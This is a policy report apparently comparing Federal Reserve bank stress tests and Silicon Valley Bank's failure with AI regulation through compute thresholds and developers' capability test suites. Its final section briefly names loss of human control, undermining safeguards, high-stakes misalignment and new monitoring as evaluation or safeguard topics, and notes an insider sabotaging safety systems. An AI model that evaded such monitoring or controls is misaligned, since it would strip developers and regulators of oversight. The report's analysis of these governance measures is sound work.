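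If the bank had failed the exercise, the public would not have found out, because the Fed published only combined results. A combined ratio can hide a large loss at one bank. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) equates one percentage point of the tested banks' capital ratio with about $115 billion, which implies risk-weighted assets of about $11.5 trillion. Silicon Valley Bank's group held $114 billion of risk-weighted assets, or 1 percent of that total. If it had lost all its CET1 capital, the combined ratio would have fallen by about 0.1 points.

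The 2024 exercise also included two market shocks for the eight largest banks, a sharp rise in long-term interest rates and a fall in rates. In both, the five hedge funds that owed each bank the most also failed. Total losses were similar, at 1.0 to 1.2 percent of risk-weighted assets, but they came from different hedge funds. When rates rose, the bonds that hedge funds had posted as collateral lost value. When rates fell, the banks' derivative contracts gained value, so the funds on the other side owed them more. A supervisor who ran only one of these shocks would have missed some of the funds that caused losses in the other.

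In 2025 the Fed turned to lending outside the banking system. Its *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2025) combined a severe global recession with a shock to non-bank financial firms, such as private credit funds. A separate market shock again included five hedge fund failures. MFA's *2025 Fed Stress Test*, a summary by the hedge fund industry's lobby, reports that banks lost about 7 percent of their loans to financial firms and stayed above their minimum capital requirements. MFA has an interest in that result, and the Fed's exercise is not enough to support its conclusion that private credit is not a systemic risk.

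This scenario would have caused large losses on Silicon Valley Bank's loans, although those loans did not cause its failure. More than half of its $74 billion of lending went to private equity and venture capital funds. A 7 percent loss on half the loans comes to $2.6 billion, or 2.3 points of its capital ratio.

The Federal Reserve announced exploratory analyses in February 2024 and February 2025, but it mentioned none when it announced the 2026 scenarios in February 2026.

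None of these exercises changed any bank's capital requirement. The Fed designed them that way, to learn about the banking system as a whole, and the stress capital buffer depends only on the severely adverse scenario. This left the Fed free to experiment, but it also meant that a bank with a terrible result would have faced no new requirement.

### A funding shock tied to market values

Fed staff have since built a model, described in the Federal Reserve's *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock, Accessible Data* (2026), that comes much closer to what happened in March 2023. The model uses a market-adjusted CET1 ratio, which reflects changes in the market value of a bank's assets. Uninsured depositors do nothing while this ratio is above 7 percent. Below that, some of them demand market rates. At 2.5 percent they all do, and the bank must pay them half a percentage point more than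 the three-month Treasury yield.

The staff ran the model on two recessions, both with unemployment at about 10 percent. In one, the ten-year Treasury yield drops to about 1 percent, as in the Fed's usual scenario. In the other, a stagflation (a recession with high inflation), the yield rises to about 5 percent. The table gives the approximate low points for the banking system before the staff raised the assumed cost of deposits.

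| Lowest ratio, percent | Recession with falling rates | Stagflation with rising rates |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio | 12 | 12.8 |
| Market-adjusted CET1 ratio | 10 | 8.5 |

The usual scenario is the harsher test of reported capital, but stagflation does more damage to market-adjusted capital. A supervisor who looked only at reported capital would conclude that the Fed had already chosen the harsher scenario.

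The averages also hide weak banks. In the stagflation scenario, many banks fell below 2.5 percent on the market-adjusted measure, and the funding shock then pushed more of them below zero. In the recession scenario with falling rates, the funding shock had almost no effect, because bond prices rose and uninsured depositors had no reason to worry.

In this model, every uninsured depositor at Silicon Valley Bank would have demanded the market rate, because the bank's CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 was only about 0.7 percent after counting all its bond losses, net of tax. With the three-month yield at 4.25 percent, the bank would have had to pay 4.75 percent on $163 billion of deposits, up from an average of about half a percent in 2022. This would have added about $6.9 billion a year to its costs, compared with pre-tax profit of $2.2 billion. Over nine quarters it would have lost about $10.6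 billion, and its reported CET1 ratio, which excludes the bond losses, would have fallen below 3 percent.

The Fed could have detected the bank's weakness without changing the definition of regulatory capital if its model had made deposit costs depend on the market value of the bonds. But its staff published this model three years after the failure, and the right trigger is easier to choose after a failure has revealed it.

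### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test does not require anyone to guess the right scenario in advance. The supervisor chooses a floor for the capital ratio and searches for the least extreme scenario that takes the bank below it. This requires a way to measure how extreme a scenario is. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

**Distance = √[(s − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (s − m)]**

Here *s* lists the values in the scenario, such as the change in interest rates and the share of loans lost, and *m* lists the values that forecasters expect. *V* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable usually varies and how closely the variables move together. The raised T turns a column into a row so that the multiplication works. Multiplying by V⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix, is equivalent to dividing by the usual variation. With a single variable, the formula reduces to the number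 of standard deviations between the scenario and the forecast. The reverse stress test finds the *s* with the smallest distance among the scenarios that leave the bank's capital ratio at or below the floor.

Silicon Valley Bank's HTM bonds provide a simple example of a reverse stress test. They had cost $91.3 billion and had a duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022. If their market value started at cost, a one-point rise in rates would reduce it by about $5.7 billion. The group had $13.7 billion of CET1 capital. If all HTM losses were deducted from that capital, before tax, a rise of 1.5 points would take the CET1 ratio below 4.5 percent, and a rise of about 2.4 points would wipe out the capital. The ten-year yield rose by 2.3 points in 2022.

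By the end of that year, the existing losses on held-to-maturity securities exceeded the group's capital, so a reverse stress test would have shown that the group needed no further shock to fail. If tax relief had covered 27.4 percent of those losses, a further rise in interest rates of about 0.8 percentage points would have been enough to make it fail.

The method becomes more useful with several variables. Suppose interest rates typically vary by one percentage point over a year, loan losses typically vary by 2 percent of loans, and the two are unrelated. The bank has $74 billion of loans. Each row of the table describes a scenario that takes the bank's capital to zero, with its bonds initially valued at cost.

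| Scenario | Rise in rates, points | Loan losses above forecast, percent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses only | 0 | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Rising rates only | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Closest combination | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Of the combinations of interest rate changes and loan losses that would sink the bank, the one closest to the forecast consists almost entirely of a change in rates. Loan losses alone would have to be more than nine standard deviations from the forecast to sink it. An examiner with this table would know to worry about rates rather than loan losses, even without having predicted the inflation of 2022.

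In many recessions, loan losses rise while interest rates fall. If the two have a correlation of −0.5, the closest scenario becomes a rate rise of 2.6 points with loan losses below forecast. This is a strong economy with rising rates, which is a fair description of much of 2022. The Fed's method starts from a rise in unemployment, so it would never produce this scenario.

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), by Thomas Breuer and three co-authors, sets a limit on how far a scenario can plausibly depart from expected conditions, then searches within that limit for the scenario that causes the largest loss. It also shows that when a tester stresses only some variables, the most plausible values for the rest are their expected values given the stressed ones. The Fed does something similar when it sets unemployment at 10 percent and lets interest rates fall. That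 is a sensible way to complete a recession scenario, but it does not help anyone decide whether a recession is the right scenario for testing a particular bank.

### What the search depends on

A reverse stress test corrects a bad choice of scenario but not a bad choice of capital measure, because the search finds only losses that the measure counts. Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory capital excluded unrealized losses on available-for-sale (AFS) and held-to-maturity (HTM) bonds. With that measure, a rate rise in the example would not directly reduce capital through bond prices, and the search would return the first row of the table, a loss of 18.5 percent of loans at a distance of 9.3. The supervisor would conclude that the bank was extremely safe.

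The search also depends on the model of losses. With the HTM bonds' duration and the group's capital at the end of 2021, the same calculation implies that rates would have to rise by about 3 percentage points to wipe out that capital. This estimate is too high because it ignores how the duration lengthened as rates rose.

A supervisor could also search for the withdrawals that would exhaust a bank's cash, instead of the losses that would exhaust its capital. Silicon Valley Bank had about $66 billion of liquid assets in February 2023, enough to cover withdrawals of roughly 40 percent of its deposits if it could have turned all those assets into cash at once. But supervisors have few past runs from which to estimate how extreme a 40 percent withdrawal is. Before March 2023, losing 85 percent of deposits in two days would have looked close to impossible, judging by earlier runs on large banks.

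Plausibility is a matter of judgement even for interest rates, which have a long history of data. If annual changes in rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a rise of 2.4 points or more has a probability of about 0.8 percent under a normal distribution. A supervisor who used only the calm years after 2008 might estimate the standard deviation at 0.7 points. The probability would then fall to about 0.03 percent, or once in several thousand years, and the supervisor might ignore the scenario. Extreme changes in interest rates are also more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

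This matters more for deciding whether to act on the dangers to one bank than for ranking them. Rising rates are Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness under both estimates, but only one estimate justifies ordering the bank to sell bonds or raise capital.

### The price of more scenarios

Banks object to extra scenarios because they make capital requirements harder to predict. Suppose a bank expects the usual recession scenario to lower its capital ratio by 2 points, which leaves its buffer at the 2.5 percent floor if it pays no dividends. If the Fed adds a scenario that lowers the ratio by 4 points and counts the worse result, the buffer rises to 4 percent. The bank may have planned its lending and dividends around the lower figure. With reverse stress tests, each bank would have its own scenario, and banks would complain, with some justification, that they were not all taking the same test.

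Running the scenarios only for information avoids this problem, but officials can then ignore the results. In February 2023, staff told the Fed's Board about the bank's losses from rising rates, and no action followed before the run. Officials could easily have failed to act on an exploratory scenario with the same finding.

In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech in Washington, Barr argued for separating stress tests from capital requirements altogether. He thought the Fed lost some of its freedom to account for differences between banks' business models when it tied the two together in 2020. A test that sets no requirement can change every year without disrupting banks' capital plans, and banks gain less by preparing for it. The weak point is enforcement, because for Barr's approach to have worked on Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors would have had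 to use the results to demand changes, and they were slow to do that with the evidence they already had.

If the Fed can run only a few extra scenarios, it has to choose them well. *Designing Stress Scenarios*, by Cecilia Parlatore and Thomas Philippon, treats each scenario as a question that a regulator puts to banks whose exposures it does not know. The best choice depends on what the regulator is still unsure about and how it can act on the results. On that view, another recession is a poor choice when the Fed has already run one every year, and a rate rise would have been a good one in early 2022. By the same logic, the Fed should not keep repeating a rate rise indefinitely.

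### Publishing the test in advance

Barr wanted the test to become less predictable, but the Fed was moving in the opposite direction. Banking trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment. The Fed said it would, and in October 2025 it published the models, the rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. Michelle Bowman said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). She complained that the test had always suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process.

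The case for disclosure rests on fairness and accuracy. The test can force a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital, so a bank that thinks the Fed's model is wrong should be able to see the model and explain why. Miran (2025), a Fed governor who voted for the change, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test had not yet faced the rigorous examination that public comment would bring. Christopher Waller, another governor, expected feedback to improve the models and scenarios. The final scenarios, issued in February 2026 after the comment period, are a modest example. They were much like the drafts, but the Fed had revised the market shock in two places to make it more consistent and plausible.

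Barr cast the only vote against the October proposals. He mainly feared that banks would shape their portfolios to suit the test. As an example, he cited banks that bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But they were short-term, so a bank would have to keep renewing them, and the price would become prohibitive as a real recession approached. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars but would have offered little protection in a real downturn.

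Barr argued that banks with the full models could go further and buy the assets whose risks the Fed underestimates. If many banks did this, they would own the same assets, and a mistake in the Fed's model would endanger the whole system. He also expected banks to neglect their own risk models in favour of the Fed's, which would leave fewer people looking for risks the Fed had missed.

He also worried that the comments would be one-sided. Banks will object to any part of a model that overstates their losses, but have no reason to mention a part that understates them. If the Fed corrects only the mistakes it hears about, capital requirements will drift downwards. A bank with many long-dated bonds, for example, would be unlikely to recommend a scenario with rising rates.

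Barr's last example was the supervisory stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that the authorities rescued in 2008. The test had become formulaic before the crisis and failed to pick up the companies' growing risks. He expected yearly consultation to slow changes to the Fed's models in the same way.

Supporters of disclosure argue that supervisors can counter gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios through regular examinations and making sure that banks hold enough capital for them, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Barr's own example gives this some support, since he acknowledges that supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, however, saw the bank change its models to improve its results in 2022 and did not stop it in time.

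The macro hedges also weaken Barr's case because banks bought them before the Fed published its full models or asked for comments on its scenarios. Banks could guess that the next scenario would be a deep recession because the previous ones had been. Keeping the details secret protects a test only if its broad outline is also hard to guess, and the direction of interest rates had been easy to guess for years.

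### What the Board decided

The Board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, with Barr again opposed. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report on the decision, describes two final rules that largely follow the 2025 proposals. One requires the Fed to invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models, and also settles the models for the 2027 test. The other introduces the two-year average, which starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have undergone public comment.

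The Fed expects the package to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their total. When the Fed proposed the changes, Barr disputed that the total would stay about the same. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relies on the banks' own estimates.

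The trade associations dropped their lawsuit on 3 December, as Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

One of the final changes partly addresses the objection to a single scenario. Banks with large trading operations will now face two market shocks every year, and the larger loss will count towards their results. The Fed had tested pairs of market shocks in its 2024 exploratory exercise, without consequences for capital.

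Using the worse of two results also makes a published test harder to exploit. If rates fall in the only scenario, a bank whose bonds count at market value has a reason to buy longer ones. If a second scenario has rates rising by the same amount, longer bonds would make the bank's worse result even worse. The bank then gains nothing from knowing both scenarios in advance, as long as the two cover the directions that matter. But the new rule applies the second shock mainly to trading positions, and it would not have applied to the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity.

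## Compute thresholds that decide which AI models are regulated

Lawmakers who want strict rules for only the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them. Congress faced a similar choice with banks and used total assets. The European Union and three American states use training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them.

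Like a bank's assets, training compute is relatively easy to measure, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. Silicon Valley Bank stayed outside the stress test while it became fragile, and a compute threshold could similarly exclude a dangerous model from regulation. Parts of the comparison fail, however, because models do not grow the way banks do.

### The thresholds in four laws

The lower of the EU AI Act's two levels applies to general-purpose models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of these models must meet requirements on documentation, transparency and copyright.

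The stricter level starts at 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* (European Commission, official online text as of 27 July 2026) presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

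The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of users.

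*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. They define a "frontier model" in almost the same words. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents.

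The three states also apply a revenue test. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. It must then write and follow a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

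| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Can a regulator add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No such power in the definitions | No such power in the definitions | No such power in the definitions |
| Who can change the threshold? | The Commission | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | The legislature; a state office may recommend changes | The legislature; a state agency may recommend changes |

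The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, which replaced much of the version she had signed in December. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, will administer the law. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027, and to publish their risk plans and hire independent auditors from 2028.

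Two of these laws became narrower before they reached their present form, much as Congress raised the bank threshold in 2018. A California Assembly committee analysis says SB 53 changed in response to opponents' concerns. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million, the bill stopped covering models below the compute threshold, and the attorney general lost the power to adjust the definition. New York's original act, according to JD Supra, covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output and defined large developers by their spending on computing, but the amended text dropped both provisions.

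California's legislature seems to have known that its law would leave some risks uncovered. It acknowledged in one of the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Counting the operations

For the language models these laws mainly have in mind, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

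**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct each parameter takes roughly twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

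The training compute for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens works out to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table compares this model with three other hypothetical models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
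| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | None |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | EU, general-purpose |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | EU, systemic risk |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | The three American states |

The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU's higher threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

An outsider can check the figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 33,000 of these chips for a week, or 3,300 for ten weeks. It would need more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company renting out the chips can see roughly how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model or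 its data.

The formula covers only one clean training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several things the total might or might not include. For example, training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier saved version. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and has to repeat a tenth of it. The total is below the EU's threshold if the repeated part is left out, but above it, at 10.45 × 10^24, if the repeated part is counted.

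*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to settle such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. They are right about most models, since a 10 percent difference affects only those near a threshold, but a developer that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to be just below one.

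### What the total misses

A model can become more dangerous while its training compute stays the same or barely rises.

One reason is that researchers find better algorithms. Only a few papers had tried to measure the rate of improvement when Heim and Koessler wrote. If, hypothetically, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. The last figure is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

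Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". If the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the student takes 5 × 10^23, the student is far below the EU's higher threshold on its own but well above it if the teacher's training counts too. The AI Act's preamble includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* reports that the Commission supports counting teacher models. The state laws count the original training run and later modifications to a model, but do not mention teacher models.

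After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. All four laws count the compute used in this post-training, but it has usually been small relative to the improvement it brings. According to Heim and Koessler, post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is equivalent to 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But even if post-training made up a fifth of all the compute, the legal total would rise only from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

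Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the compute total, partly because it usually came to about 1 percent of pre-training compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent of the total, so lawmakers were wise to include it. If reinforcement learning keeps using more compute, the total will reflect more of its effect.

Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it first works through the problem in 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model built to work this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the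 smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed its more capable successor.

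These cases show that compute ranks the leading models badly, but it may still separate leading models from ordinary ones. A 20-fold gain from post-training exceeds the tenfold gap between the EU's higher threshold and the American one, but it is small compared with the thousandfold gap between 10^23 and 10^26, so a model far enough below the frontier is unlikely to catch up through post-training. Compute is least reliable within about a factor of ten or twenty of a threshold, where regulators most need help deciding.

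### The argument over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but accept much of the criticism. They say that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

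They conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. A crude measure is acceptable for deciding which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, because a mistake at that stage has relatively minor consequences. Expensive safeguards should depend on what the tests find. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

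The case for using compute even as a filter is practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. Training also costs more as compute rises, so the threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

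One argument for compute thresholds is that they are hard to game, since a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. This argument is convincing for large reductions. But a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could avoid all three state laws by cutting the run about 6 percent, and the model would probably lose very little capability.

In a 2024 paper, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose and did not accurately represent the laws that use them. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

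Events since then support Hooker's view of how quickly the thresholds would become outdated. OpenAI released o1 four months after Heim and Koessler's paper first appeared, and other leading developers soon copied its approach. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains what regulators lose if pre-training matters less. While progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could track chips and energy to see who was advancing, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

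Heim and Koessler have the better argument about the purpose of the thresholds, at least for the EU. A developer there can contest the presumption and the Commission can look below the threshold, so 10^25 FLOP is where the inquiry starts. The state laws use compute more rigidly, because they exclude any model below 10^26 FLOP regardless of what anyone learns about it. However, they mainly require developers to plan, publish and report, and these duties are light enough to impose on the basis of a crude filter.

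Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. Their rule would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. It would cover all the company's frontier work, as well as risks that do not come from any one model, such as an insider sabotaging its safety systems. It would also avoid most disputes over how to count a training run. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so the spending threshold could be high enough to exempt nearly everyone else.

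The states have gone partway by adding a revenue test, but it applies only to companies that also meet the compute threshold. A rich company whose best model was trained with just under 10^26 operations is exempt, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to cover such companies. Their proposal would miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Bank rules already apply to firms, and Silicon Valley Bank's case shows that regulating firms does not by itself solve the problem of choosing the right measure.

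### How far the comparison with banks holds

Several writers on AI policy borrow from financial regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial services and insurance as fields where American law regulates companies because their products change too fast. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that large AI developers may need "macroprudential" oversight, a banking term for rules that protect the whole system, not just one firm. Lawfare has published a design for a self-regulatory organisation like the one American stockbrokers already have. It would be an industry body under government supervision, and its rules would bind all frontier developers.

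Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with other initial filters, such as the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks. They do not use banks as an example, so this report bases the closer comparison with Silicon Valley Bank's asset threshold on the laws themselves.

Assets and compute have much the same weakness as proxies. A bank's assets indicate how much damage its failure might do, but not how likely it is to fail. Training compute similarly gives a rough idea of what a model can do, without showing how well its developer has protected it or who wants to misuse it. The Fed had less excuse for relying on size, though, because it already had better indicators, such as uninsured deposits. AI regulators have no equally cheap alternative to compute. Heim and Koessler note that capability tests are expensive, hard to verify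 and easier to manipulate than a compute total.

Delays are shorter under the AI laws, which do not average a model's compute over time. Silicon Valley Bank's first stress test was due about three years after it crossed the asset threshold. The AI laws' revenue test does lag, because it uses the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up with a frontier model earns $200 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, and Illinois allows it another 90 days before it must hire an auditor. That deadline falls about fifteen months after the start of 2028, and for at least half of those months the start-up's revenue would already have passed $500 million. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, the largest training runs would grow more than fivefold over the fifteen months.

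The thresholds can also become outdated. Current proposals for banks would raise the dollar thresholds as the economy grows. For AI, it is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute then produces the same capability, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small companies can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also stop covering older models that are no less dangerous than before.

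The EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold looks like the best safeguard against a case like Silicon Valley Bank's. The Commission can use this power only if it knows about the model, and a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify it under the compute rule. The Commission must also be willing to act. The Fed had similar discretion over banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size and chose lighter rules.

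The biggest difference is that a developer decides how much compute to use, while Silicon Valley Bank's growth depended largely on how much money its customers raised, which it could not fully control or predict. A training run can take tens of thousands of chips, so a developer plans it carefully and knows beforehand whether it will cross a threshold. California's definition therefore includes developers that have begun training and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that can prepare before it crosses has much less need for a long transition.

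This advantage has limits. A model's total training compute can keep rising after release if the developer keeps training it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how the law should treat a model that learns continuously while people use it. More importantly, a developer can plan the compute but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. Silicon Valley Bank's managers could be surprised by how large their bank became, whereas an AI developer is more likely to be surprised by what the model can do.

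A gap in the threshold may also matter more for AI than for banks. Silicon Valley Bank had examiners even while it was outside the stress test. A developer whose models stay below 10^26 operations has no comparable examiner under the three state laws, although ordinary civil and criminal law still applies. California's law encourages such a developer to report critical safety incidents but does not require it.

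## Fixed test suites for AI models and the risks they omit

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but it doesn't measure what those models can do. To find out, developers mostly run fixed suites of tests, such as programming problems or simulated computer break-ins, and compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. As with the Fed's stress test, a danger cannot affect the results if nobody has written a test for it.

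Developers usually write the tests, set the thresholds and judge the results, so in one respect the suites are closer to the tests Silicon Valley Bank ran on itself. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ball and Ramakrishnan, among others, have compared AI regulation with financial regulation in general terms. The narrower parallels below, between test suites and bank stress tests, are this report's inferences from the two sets of records, not claims by the developers or evaluators.

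### From test results to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "tracked categories" of capabilities that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI describes a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

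OpenAI first runs automated tests, which are cheap enough to repeat often. If the scores suggest that a model may have reached a level, experts examine it more closely. An internal safety group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A formula sets the stress capital buffer, but the leaders' decision depends on judgement, because the levels are described in words and no test score is equivalent to them.

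In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The designation required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI had set the threshold before deciding on the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI still had not specified its response to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, in August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again and introducing new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

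A safeguard can also restrict what a released model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

The European Union has its own list of risks in a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists four risks that every developer who signs the chapter must assess, and includes a request to look for others. The table compares these four risks with OpenAI's list.

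| Danger | EU code | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | One of the four | Tracked, with thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | One of the four, together with chemical and biological weapons | Research category, no threshold |
| Cyberattacks | One of the four | Tracked, with thresholds |
| Loss of human control over a model | One of the four | Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards are research categories, no threshold |
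| Harmful manipulation | One of the four | Outside the framework |
| AI that improves AI | Not one of the four | Tracked, with thresholds |

The research categories and the treatment of persuasion come from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI put a danger in a research category if it could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. This is reasonable for a danger nobody knows how to measure, but it means that no test result in that category can trigger a safeguard by crossing a threshold.

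Other developers draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names "high-stakes misalignment" as a subject of the evaluations under its safety framework, along with chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. (Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developer did not intend.)

### The break-in that no score measured
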